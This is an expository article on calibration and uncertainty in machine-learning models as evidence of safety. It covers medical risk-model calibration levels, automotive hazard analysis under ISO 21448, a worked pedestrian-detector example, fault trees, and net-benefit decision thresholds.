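# Calibration and Uncertainty as Safety Criteria for Machine-Learning Models

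## What calibration, uncertainty and hazard mean

Many machine-learning models attach a probability to their output. A network that reads retinal photographs gives a probability of disease, a car's object detector gives a probability that the shape ahead is a pedestrian, and a chatbot may report 90% confidence in its answer. Doctors, drivers and other software act on these numbers. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so that about 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% turn out true. Safety engineers work with hazards, which are the ways a product could hurt somebody. Whether good calibration can count as evidence of safety depends on how it relates to these hazards.

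### Calibration

A probabilistic prediction is a number between 0 and 1 for an event that will either occur or not. Write Y = 1 if it occurs and Y = 0 if it does not. A model is calibrated if, for every value p that it outputs,

P(Y = 1 | stated risk = p) = p.

The bar means "given that", so the formula covers only the cases that received the value p, and the event must occur in a share p of them. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain this with eye scans: half of the retinas given a 50% chance of disease should be diseased, and eight in ten of those given an 80% chance. If 100 patients are each given a 20% chance of disease, about 20 of them should have it. Random variation gives that count a standard deviation of about 4, so 17 or 25 would be no cause for concern, but 35 would mean that the model underestimates the risk in this group.

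In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid described a calibration check for rain forecasts in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. The check groups days with similar forecasts and plots the proportion of rainy days in each group against the forecast. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The same idea applies to intervals, so 75% of a forecaster's 75% intervals should contain the true value.

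A predicted probability can refer to the event or to the model's own answer, and the same error has a different name in each case. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 2% risk of illness and classifies them as "healthy", but 10% of them turn out to be ill. The model underestimates the risk. It is also overconfident, because its implied confidence in "healthy" is 98% and that answer is right only 90% of the time.

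### Accuracy, discrimination and sharpness

Calibration is easy to confuse with other good qualities of a model. Three ways of assigning risks to 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease, illustrate the difference.

| Method | Stated risks | Cases expected | Cases observed | AUROC | Accuracy at a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for everyone | 10% for all 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 90% |
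| Informed model | 2% for 800 (16 ill), 42% for 200 (84 ill) | 100 | 100 | 0.86 | 90% |
| Informed model, halved | 1% for the same 800, 21% for the same 200 | 50 | 100 | 0.86 | 90% |

Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no answers, is 90% in every row. No stated risk reaches 50%, so each method in effect answers "healthy" in all 1,000 cases and is right in 900 of them.

Discrimination is how well the scores rank cases. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model that gives every patient the base rate as their score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing whom to treat. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a paper on forecasting heavy rain, similarly describes the base rate of rain as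 useful only as a reference.

Halving every score a model produces doesn't change how it ranks cases, but it ruins the calibration. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example using ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but surgeons who followed the new probabilities would not offer advanced surgery to anyone.

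This happens with real models, in milder form. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold for treatment, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham 206. Choosing the model with the higher AUROC would therefore have nearly doubled the number of men selected for treatment.

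The informed model and the base rate are both calibrated, but they differ in sharpness. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are or, for a yes-or-no event, how far they move from the base rate towards 0 and 1. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) points out that sharpness is a feature of the forecast alone, so anyone can compute it without seeing the outcomes. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) combine the two in a rule that forecasters still use, which is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Without the calibration condition, the rule would reward overconfidence.

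### Four levels of calibration

Medical statisticians grade calibration in four levels, each including the ones below it. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) describes these levels for models that predict a yes-or-no event.

Mean calibration requires only that the average stated risk equal the overall event rate. A model that gives everyone the base rate meets this requirement, and so does one whose stated risks are far too high for young patients and correspondingly too low for old ones. The ADNEX model did not meet it when researchers tested the model on 894 women, because 434 of them had a malignant tumour, 23% more than the sum of the stated risks.

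Weak calibration also looks at the spread of the stated risks, and it uses two numbers from a small regression. Write logit(p) for the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and fit

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(stated risk).

The coefficient b is the calibration slope. To find the calibration intercept, the statistician fixes b at 1 and fits only a. The a fitted together with b is a different quantity. A model is weakly calibrated if the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1.

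An intercept above 0 means that the stated risks are too low on average, and one below 0 means that they are too high. The intercept is on the log-odds scale, so raising e to the power of the intercept gives a multiplier on the odds. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 in that test, which gives a multiplier of about 2.25. If the error were only a uniform shift on the log-odds scale, women told that their risk was 10% (odds of 1 to 9) would actually have had a risk of about 20% (odds of 1 to 4).

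A slope below 1 means that the stated risks are too extreme, too high for patients at high risk and too low for patients at low risk. This is the usual sign of overfitting, where a model has learned the noise in its training data. A slope above 1 means that the stated risks are too close to the average. ADNEX's slope was 0.93, close to the ideal of 1. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease that had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Considering the slope alone, a stated risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of 80%, and a stated risk of 10% to an actual risk of 20%. The model also had an intercept of −1.04, which means that it overestimated risk overall.

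Validation studies can confuse readers by reporting calibration measures with opposite sign conventions. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a paper on a dementia risk score, reports both the calibration intercept and the mean stated risk minus the observed incidence. A positive intercept means the score underestimates risk, while a positive difference means it overestimates risk. The paper's intercepts of +0.001 and +0.002 therefore describe the same near-perfect agreement as its differences of −0.003 and −0.002 percentage points.

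Standard fitting methods for logistic regression guarantee weak calibration, meaning a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, on the data used to build the model, even if the model is poor. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients in whom two predictors interacted strongly, and fitted a model without the interaction. The intercept and slope were perfect, but the detailed calibration curve still deviated from the diagonal.

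Moderate calibration, the formula given earlier, means that among cases with stated risk p, a share p have the event. Analysts check it by plotting observed risk against stated risk, and the expected calibration error summarizes the plot in one number. The hierarchy paper recommends at least 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a usable plot. It also proves that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model are, on average, no worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

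Strong calibration requires the stated risk to match the event rate for every combination of predictor values. A model can be moderately calibrated and fail this, because the patients who share a stated risk of 25% may include some whose true risk is 15% and others whose true risk is 35%. The hierarchy paper calls strong calibration a utopia. In its simulations, four predictors with three values each made 81 combinations. With 100 test patients, many combinations held a single patient, whose observed event rate could only be 0 or 1. With 10,000 patients for building the model and 10,000 for testing it, the observed rates still differed from the stated risks. With 10 million for each, they nearly matched. The paper adds that trying to achieve strong calibration in practice tends to produce overcomplicated models that overfit.

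None of the four definitions comes with a tolerance, and real models never hit 0 and 1 exactly. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) had to choose some:

- for mean calibration, an average stated risk within 0.01 of the true average;
- for weak calibration, also an intercept within 0.1 of 0 and a slope within 0.1 of 1;
- for moderate calibration, also an average gap between stated and true risk of at most 0.015;
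- for approximate strong calibration, also a gap of at most 0.03 at the 90th percentile of cases.

At an event rate of 3%, the study multiplies the limits on the probability scale by 0.3, since 0.01 is a large error when the average risk is 0.03. The limits are conventions, so the study also repeats the classification with every limit halved and again with every limit doubled. It can grade strong calibration only because its data are simulated and the true risks are known.

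### Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty from ignorance

A model may output 50% because the outcome really is a toss-up, or because it has never met a case like this one. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from the world aleatoric, from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, and uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge epistemic, from the Greek for knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, wrote the survey to which most later work refers. The standard formula measures uncertainty as entropy, H, which is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certainty:

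H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D).

Here D is the training data and J is whatever the modeller does not know about how the outcomes arise. The left side is the total uncertainty, averaged over possible datasets. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which would remain even if the modeller learned J. The last term is the epistemic part, which learning J would remove. It is the mutual information between J and the outcome.

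Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is pure chance to a spectator but partly predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) argues more generally that a richer model can capture structure that a simpler one treats as noise. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the two-way view is contradictory.

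Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes, but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition can disagree with the formula above, which matters for safety. In Young's example, the input is either 0 or 1, and all the training data come from input 0, where the label is a coin flip. The model must predict the label at input 1, which equals a hidden bit J. By the formula, the entire uncertainty of one bit is epistemic, since knowing J would settle the answer. A single example at input 1 would remove this uncertainty, but a million more at input 0 would not reduce it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from somewhere else removes. Rudner and Toner's self-driving car, trained in San Francisco and sent to Boston in winter, faces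 the second kind, because more driving in San Francisco will not teach it about snow.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured something similar in medicine. They trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk on synthetic data built from real patients, and applied them to the same 100 women. The models came from 594 combinations of reasonable choices (the algorithm, the definition of tumour size, the hospital that supplied the training data), with 100 training samples for each. When only the sample varied, the middle 95% of a woman's predicted risks spanned 0.22 on average with 400 training patients, and 0.04 with 10,000. When the other choices varied as well, the average span was still 0.39 with 10,000 patients, and for one woman it was 0.99, almost the whole scale. Average AUROC stayed between 0.92 and 0.93, and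 calibration across the 100 women hardly changed. Calibration is measured over groups, so it does not show how much one patient's predicted risk would differ under another equally reasonable model.

Nobody can observe which of those risks was the true one for a given woman. She either has cancer or does not, and she belongs to many groups (women of her age, women of her age with her blood values, and so on), each with its own event rate. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) concludes that an individual risk exists only relative to a stated body of information, and that even then we usually cannot compute it. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows how little we can learn about individual risks from outcomes. Suppose half of all people are certain to have the event, the other half are certain not to, and no feasible computation can tell them apart. A model that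 gives everyone a 50% risk is wrong about every person, yet no realistic test on outcomes could refute it.

An empirical test of an uncertainty estimate therefore requires a collection of cases. If a model gives a patient a 70% chance of becoming ill and the patient stays well, that outcome alone does not show that the estimate was wrong.

### Harm, hazard and risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, collects the basic definitions that safety engineers have settled on. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Safety is freedom from risk that society does not tolerate, so some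 risk always remains. The guide advises against using "safe" as an adjective because the public takes it to mean no risk at all.

"Risk" thus has two meanings. A doctor's "20% risk" is a probability that doesn't account for severity. Phrases such as "stated risk" and "overestimation of risk" use this medical sense, and the engineers' sense applies where severity is involved.

Under the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, carmakers grade hazards by severity, exposure and controllability. Severity is the extent of the harm, and exposure is the likelihood of being in the operating situation where the fault matters. No Magic, a maker of engineering software, lists the severity classes as running from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries) and the exposure classes from E0 (incredibly unlikely) to E4 (high probability). Controllability is whether the people involved can still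 avert the injury. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that fail on a dark, winding country road, though the same failure would be only a nuisance at noon.

A wrong probability fits awkwardly into this scheme. The Johner Institute's *hazard and hazardous situation*, guidance for makers of medical devices, says that incorrect information cannot injure anyone directly but is part of a chain of causes that may end in a hazard. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) limits ISO 26262 to hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A neural network that gives 99% to a wrong answer may be running exactly as its engineers built it, so its error may not count as a malfunction.

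### Why "well calibrated" is not yet a safety claim

Calibration depends on both the model and the population it is used on. Gneiting and colleagues call it a joint property of the predictions and the events, so a change in either can make it worse. A model built in a university hospital, where disease is common, will tend to overestimate risk in a district hospital where it is rarer, even if the model is unchanged. Rudner and Toner warn that calibration is not guaranteed to hold on data that differ meaningfully from the training data. Even within one population, overall calibration can be misleading. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) constructs a model that is moderately calibrated overall but leads to harmful decisions among both men and women.

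A hazard belongs to a system in a situation, so the same model, with the same calibration, can create different hazards in different uses. Suppose an object detector gives a 1% chance of an obstacle to each of 10,000 stretches of road, and exactly 100 of them contain one. The detector is perfectly calibrated at that value. If a delivery robot moves at walking pace and drives on whenever the chance is below 2%, it will have up to 100 bumps. A lorry following the same rule on a motorway will have up to 100 high-speed collisions. Lowering the lorry's limit to 0.5% makes it brake for all 100 obstacles, but also 9,900 times when there is no obstacle, with traffic close behind.

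## From a wrong confidence estimate to a named hazard

The delivery robot and the lorry had the same detector, but only the lorry was likely to kill someone if the detector was wrong. Engineers find such differences before an accident by tracing, step by step, how a wrong probability in a particular product could lead to a particular injury. ISO 26262 is little help with this, because it covers only malfunctions. ISO (2022) addressed the gap with a companion standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers hazards in vehicles whose parts all work as designed, and its introduction specifically mentions machine learning. ISO is preparing a second edition, which reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, according to ISS, the Serbian standards institute.

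### The chain in ISO 21448

The standard explains harm that occurs without a fault as a chain of causes. In one example, an automatic emergency brake misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead on a motorway.

1. The system has a weakness, or "functional insufficiency". The brake's software misclassifies some objects.
2. A triggering condition in the scene activates the weakness, such as a sign that resembles the back of a van.
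3. The component gives a wrong output ("vehicle ahead"), which the standard terms an output insufficiency.
4. The vehicle as a whole behaves hazardously, by braking hard on an open road.
5. Harm follows if the scene also contains someone whom the braking can hurt, such as a motorcyclist close behind, and nobody averts the collision in time.

A wrong confidence estimate often does not lead to harm. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) stresses that a weakness leads to a hazard only in specific driving scenarios.

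The specification can also be the weakness. The lorry's 2% rule, for example, was dangerous, and no measurement of calibration would have shown this.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on that term. They propose working backwards from harm and defining hazardous behaviour as any behaviour that can lead to a hazard. They add that such behaviour is often an omission, as when a car fails to increase its distance from a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. A model that is too sure that the road is clear typically causes this kind of omission.

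### Confidence in the Bosch lists

Engineers at Bosch, the German car-parts maker, asked why neural networks have these weaknesses. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) listed nine underlying problems, or "safety concerns", for networks that interpret a vehicle's surroundings. One is unreliable confidence information. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) revised the list after discussions with other safety specialists. The new list has fourteen concerns in four groups: the open world, the data, the characteristics of neural networks, and their evaluation. The third group includes the concern about confidence, now broadened and renamed "uncertainty quantification challenges". Both lists rest on expert judgement, and neither paper measures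 how often each concern leads to an accident.

The engineers give several reasons for distrusting a network's confidence. Networks trained in the standard way tend to be overconfident, so they need a separate calibration step. That calibration gets worse on data unlike the training data. Willers and colleagues cite a mathematical result that networks built from ReLUs, a very common type of unit, can give probabilities arbitrarily close to 100% for inputs far from their training data.

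Another reason concerns softmax, the formula that most classifiers use to turn raw scores into probabilities. If the network gives class k a raw score z_k, softmax gives that class the probability

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all the classes on the network's list. The probabilities always add up to 1, so something that is on nobody's list still has to receive a label from it. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which were missing from many datasets when they first appeared on the roads. Suppose a network knows only pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and gives a scooter rider raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into a 94% probability of "pedestrian". That number compares three options, all of them wrong, and a planner that reads it as a 94% chance of a pedestrian will expect the rider to move at walking pace.

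Engineers can add a second output that estimates how far to trust the first, but Abrecht and colleagues warn that this estimate also comes from a network and can fail to generalise in the same way.

Other safety measures depend on good confidence estimates. Willers and colleagues at Bosch say that a car that could detect when its camera network was unreliable could give more weight to another sensor, start an emergency manoeuvre or hand over to the driver. Their table of remedies lists reliable confidence against five of nine concerns, including unfamiliar data and rare critical situations. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of an object 100 metres ahead that the vision system cannot identify. The car should slow down and move closer until the system can identify it. A wrong confidence estimate is therefore a weakness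 in itself and also disables a defence against other weaknesses. ISO 21448 uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiencies" for weaknesses that cause hazardous behaviour only in combination. An example would be a network that misclassifies a cyclist, together with a monitor that fails to detect the error.

### Errors that cause no hazard

A confident mistake can be harmless. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that meets an unfamiliar road sign requiring drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for a sign without that requirement, the car may drive into the junction, but if it mistakes it for another sign that means "stop", the car still stops and the error has no hazardous effect. The two errors count equally in a calibration score. Willers and colleagues note that a car travelling at 30 km/h is in no danger of hitting a pedestrian 500 metres away whom it fails to detect,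 yet standard metrics give that pedestrian the same weight as one directly in front of the car.

A learned component can also contribute to a hazard when its outputs are accurate. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) sorts the ways a component can contribute into four categories, two of which involve accurate outputs. In one example, a lane-keeping system correctly locates lane markings and accurately measures the distance to them, but they are old markings that roadworkers have removed and that are still faintly visible. The car follows them into the neighbouring lane. This is why Smith and colleagues want engineers to use the categories alongside traditional failure-mode analysis, which starts from components that fail.

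To identify hazards from a list of a model's errors, an analyst has to connect each error to what the vehicle does in response.

### A hazard statement with six fields

One way to make this connection is to write each hazard as a sentence with six fields:

- the estimate, including the event that it refers to;
- the direction of the error;
- the triggering condition;
- the person or software that uses the estimate;
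- the action that follows;
- the harm.

The fields follow the ISO 21448 chain from the triggering condition onwards. The weakness inside the network has no field, because testers can measure a wrong probability without knowing what produced it. Abrecht and colleagues would object that engineers also need to know the source, because the same wrong output can have different causes that need different remedies. Splitting statements by triggering condition partly answers this objection. A detector that misses pedestrians both at dusk and when its lens is dirty gets two statements, each with its own test and remedy.

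The direction field should record whether the probability of the named event is too low or too high. "Overconfident" is not precise enough, because a detector can be overconfident either that a pedestrian is there or that nobody is, and the car then makes opposite mistakes.

### A pedestrian detector at dusk

A car travelling at 50 km/h might have a camera that estimates the probability of a pedestrian in its path, and software that brakes hard if the probability is 30% or more. The triggering conditions involve dusk, which must be measurable to be tested for. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) sets measurable limits of this kind for an automated parking system, and defines twilight as light between 0.0011 and 10.8 lux.

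Suppose engineers test the detector on two kinds of twilight scene, with 100 of each. In the first kind, the background is dark and any pedestrian wears dark clothes. The detector gives each scene a 10% chance of containing a pedestrian, but 48 of the 100 contain one. In the second kind, a lit poster beside the road shows a life-size person. The detector gives each scene a 40% chance, but only 2 contain a real pedestrian in the car's path.

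| Field | Missed pedestrian | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Probability of a pedestrian in the car's path | Probability of a pedestrian in the car's path |
| Direction | Too low (10% stated, 48% observed) | Too high (40% stated, 2% observed) |
| Triggering condition | Twilight, dark clothes, dark background | Twilight, lit poster of a person |
| User | Emergency-braking software | Emergency-braking software |
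| Action | The car keeps its speed | The car brakes hard |
| Harm | The car hits the pedestrian | The vehicle behind hits the car |

The first statement can be written as a sentence: "At twilight, the detector assigns too low a probability to a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, so the braking software does not slow the car and the car hits the pedestrian." The detector is overconfident that the road is clear, because its implied confidence is 90% but it is right in 52 out of 100 scenes.

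With correct probabilities of 48% and 2%, the car would have braked in the first kind of scene and driven on in the second. It would still have made 52 needless stops and missed 2 pedestrians, and only a detector with better discrimination could avoid these errors. Pooling the 200 scenes would have hidden both problems, because the detector's mean calibration at twilight was perfect. Its probabilities added up to 10 + 40 = 50 pedestrians, and there were 48 + 2 = 50.

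How long the error lasts also matters. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, criticise ISO 21448 for having no concept of an error that is harmless for a moment but dangerous if it persists. They propose that engineers specify a "hazardous error pattern", such as the total time for which a detector misses an obstacle during an approach. The car in the example covers 13.9 metres a second at 50 km/h and needs about 12 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². If the pedestrian comes into view at 40 metres, the car can travel 28 metres, or 2 seconds, before it must brake. A low score in one video frame, a tenth of a second long, therefore does no harm if the next frames are right, but a low score that lasts more than 2 seconds makes a collision unavoidable by braking alone.

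On a slippery road, where the car might manage only 5 m/s², the limit falls to 1.5 seconds. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use road friction as their example of a condition that affects the harm but not the camera's input. Tests on recorded images alone would miss its effect, so the engineers have to include friction when they calculate how long an error the car can tolerate.

Needless braking also becomes dangerous if it lasts too long, and how long is too long depends on the vehicle behind. Suppose the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. If the car brakes for a tenth of a second and then holds its new speed, the gap between them shrinks by about 1.2 metres. If it brakes for a full second, the gap shrinks by 12 metres, more than many drivers leave in town.

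Whether misses or false alarms deserve more attention depends on who else can prevent the harm. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) reports on a hazard workshop for SMIRK, a research prototype of a pedestrian emergency brake. The participants concluded that the main hazards came from false alarms. A human driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses, but if SMIRK brakes for no reason, the car behind may run into the vehicle. This reasoning holds only with an attentive driver at the wheel. In a driverless taxi with the same detector, nobody could brake after a miss, so misses would probably be the greater hazard.

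### Placing the statement in a fault tree

A hazard statement describes one route to an accident, and there are usually others. Engineers show how these routes combine in a fault tree, a diagram with the unwanted event at the top and its causes branching below. An AND gate means all the causes beneath it must occur together, and an OR gate means any one is enough.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance describe how to build a tree for hazards that depend on the surroundings. They start from the hazard and separate the events that lead up to it (a person is present, the detector fails to see them) from those that follow it (the car brakes late, it hits them). Then they ask for the causes of each event, and the causes of those causes, until they reach events that they cannot divide further. To each of these they attach measurable conditions such as light, rain, fog and speed. A tree for the first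 dusk statement might look like this:

- The car hits a pedestrian at twilight (AND)
  - A pedestrian is in the car's path: 1 in 1,000 approaches
  - The automatic brake does not act in time (OR)
    - The pedestrian score stays below 30% for more than 2 seconds: 2%
    - An electronic fault blocks the braking command: 0.1%
  - The driver does not brake in time: 10%

The numbers are invented, and those below the first line apply when a pedestrian is present. If the causes are independent, the OR gate gives the brake a failure probability of 1 − 0.98 × 0.999, or about 2.1%. The AND gate multiplies the three branches, 0.001 × 0.021 × 0.1, to give about 2 collisions per million approaches. The low score accounts for about 95% of the brake's failures, so more reliable electronics would barely reduce the total.

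Independence is a poor assumption here because twilight also makes it harder for the driver to see. If the driver misses half of the pedestrians whom the detector misses, the estimate rises to about 10 collisions per million, nearly five times as many. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance convert their tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which one condition, such as the light level, can influence several events. While the car is driving, the software uses the current light, weather and speed to recalculate its confidence that the detector is working safely.

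Their implementation is a proof of concept, and its probabilities initially come from experts. They also use a learning algorithm to refine the limits of safe operation from simulated drives, but the resulting rules need human review. One published rule excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h in certain light and fog, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h in the same light and fog if the rain is not too heavy.

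Fault trees are also difficult to apply to networks because, as Willers and colleagues note, engineers can hardly ever establish why a network gave a particular output. In the dusk example, the tree stops at the score staying too low, and the 2% for that event has to come from tests. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept this limit and include error patterns as events in the tree. They work down from the vehicle's behaviour to derive how often each pattern may be allowed to occur, and that rate becomes a requirement on the network.

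### Hazards that nobody has listed

Engineers will miss some problems, however carefully they write such statements. The Bosch list grew from nine concerns to fourteen in four years, and the Bosch team says nobody can anticipate every rare case on the road. Willers and colleagues think engineers can find unknown problems only by chance, through randomly collected driving data.

This objection is correct, but it applies mainly to one field of the statement, the triggering conditions, which nobody can list in full. The designers know which probabilities their model produces, which software or people use them and what actions can follow. A wrong probability is either too high or too low, and the possible injuries are mostly familiar. Engineers can therefore write the statement without specifying the triggering condition ("in some condition not yet identified, the pedestrian score is too low")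 and protect against the hazard with a second sensor or a lower speed.

ISO 21448 also allows for unknown conditions. It divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the standard's method as shrinking the unknown hazardous area until no unreasonable risk remains. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), which presents a complete safety argument for the SMIRK prototype, summarises the steps. Engineers first test the hazardous scenarios they know, then search for new ones and add any they find to the known set. They then estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet a hazardous scenario they have not found, and change the design if the remaining risk is too high.

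The standard also requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles on the road after sale. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that some risk always remains because developers cannot foresee every situation in an open world. If field evidence shows that developers underestimated the risk, they should reassess and update the system, and in severe cases take the fleet off the road.

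This is a reasonable answer for new conditions such as electric scooters, which a fleet meets often and its makers can add to the training data. It is weaker for rare and severe events. The estimate of what remains unknown assumes that future surprises will resemble past ones, and the National Academies point out that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. Monitoring also finds a problem only after a vehicle has encountered it.

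If the cars send back only scenes in which the detector was unsure, the manufacturer will never see the pedestrian in dark clothes, because the detector was 90% sure that the road was clear. So something other than the detector's score has to flag confidence errors. In the dusk example, the car could save a recording whenever the driver brakes hard while the pedestrian probability is below 30%, and an engineer could check whether somebody was there.

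## When a stated risk triggers an action

The pedestrian detector was dangerous at dusk because the car's braking threshold of 30% lay between the stated risk (10% in the scenes with dark clothing) and the true risk (48%). With a 1% threshold, the car would have braked in all 200 test scenes, whether or not the probabilities were right. A wrong probability changes what a system does only if it and the true probability are on opposite sides of the threshold. Whether a calibration error is hazardous therefore depends on the threshold, and the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

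### Thresholds as cost ratios

Suppose that treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who has a disease and does harm C to a patient who does not. For a patient whose true risk is p, the expected gain from treatment is

p × B − (1 − p) × C.

The expected gain from treatment is zero at the risk t for which C / B = t / (1 − t), where C is the harm of a false positive and B is the benefit of a true positive. Treatment is worthwhile only above t. A doctor who starts treating at risk t is therefore acting as if the harm of a false positive were t / (1 − t) times the benefit of a true positive.

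At a threshold of 20%, the ratio of harm to benefit is one quarter. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, translate this into a rule a clinician might use: do no more than five biopsies to find one cancer. American guidelines of 2013 recommended statins for people with a ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease above 7.5%. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that this threshold implies the benefit to someone who would otherwise develop the disease is about 12 times the harm to someone who would not.

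The same arithmetic can show that a threshold is badly chosen. A 30% threshold for braking is right only if a needless stop does 43% as much harm as braking for a real pedestrian does good. If the car's engineers think the true figure is 1%, the threshold should also be about 1% (0.01/1.01). Better calibration of the detector would not correct a badly chosen threshold.

### Net benefit

To judge a model at a given threshold, analysts count the true positives (TP) and false positives (FP) among n patients, and weight the false ones by the cost ratio:

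net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

A patient counts as positive if their stated risk is at least t. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0. Treating everyone has a positive net benefit if t is below the event rate and a negative one if t is above it. Decision analysts call a model harmful if either policy has a higher net benefit, since doctors would then do better without the model. This sense of harm is narrower than the safety engineer's because it only compares policies, so a model that passes the test can still contribute to injuries.

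Consider 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a disease, and a threshold of 10%. Nine false positives then cancel out one true positive.

| Policy | Patients treated | With disease | Without disease | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 0.111 |
| Model that underestimates risk | 350 | 130 | 220 | 0.106 |
| Same ranking, recalibrated | 650 | 190 | 460 | 0.139 |

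Compared with treating everyone, the model that underestimates risk spares 580 healthy patients but misses 70 sick ones. At nine to one, sparing 580 people is worth about 64 true positives, which is less than the 70 missed, so the model is harmful at this threshold. The recalibrated version has the same AUROC but the highest net benefit of the four policies, because it misses only 10 sick patients while still sparing 340 healthy ones.

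Doctors who weigh the harms and benefits of an action differently will choose different thresholds. In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curves, which plot net benefit against the threshold for a model and for the two default policies, treating everyone and treating no one. A model is useful over the range of thresholds where its curve is highest. In *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, Hoessly (2026) warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold does not reflect the real harms and benefits of the action.

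### Which errors make a model harmful

Van Calster and Vickers used simulated patients to find out when miscalibration makes a model harmful. Each population had 500,000 people and one predictor, which followed a bell curve with a higher mean in people who had the event. A larger difference in means made the groups easier to tell apart, and the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.998. The event rate was 1%, 20% or 70%. Because the researchers knew both groups' curves, they could calculate each person's true risk. They then distorted these risks by changing the calibration intercept or the slope.

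Every kind of miscalibration reduced net benefit, but only some kinds made a model harmful.

| Error in the stated risks | Threshold below the event rate | Threshold above the event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Sometimes worse than treating everyone | Not harmful |
| Too high | Not harmful | Sometimes worse than treating no one |
| Too extreme (slope below 1) | Sometimes worse than treating everyone | Sometimes worse than treating no one |
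| Too close to the average (slope above 1) | Not harmful | Not harmful |

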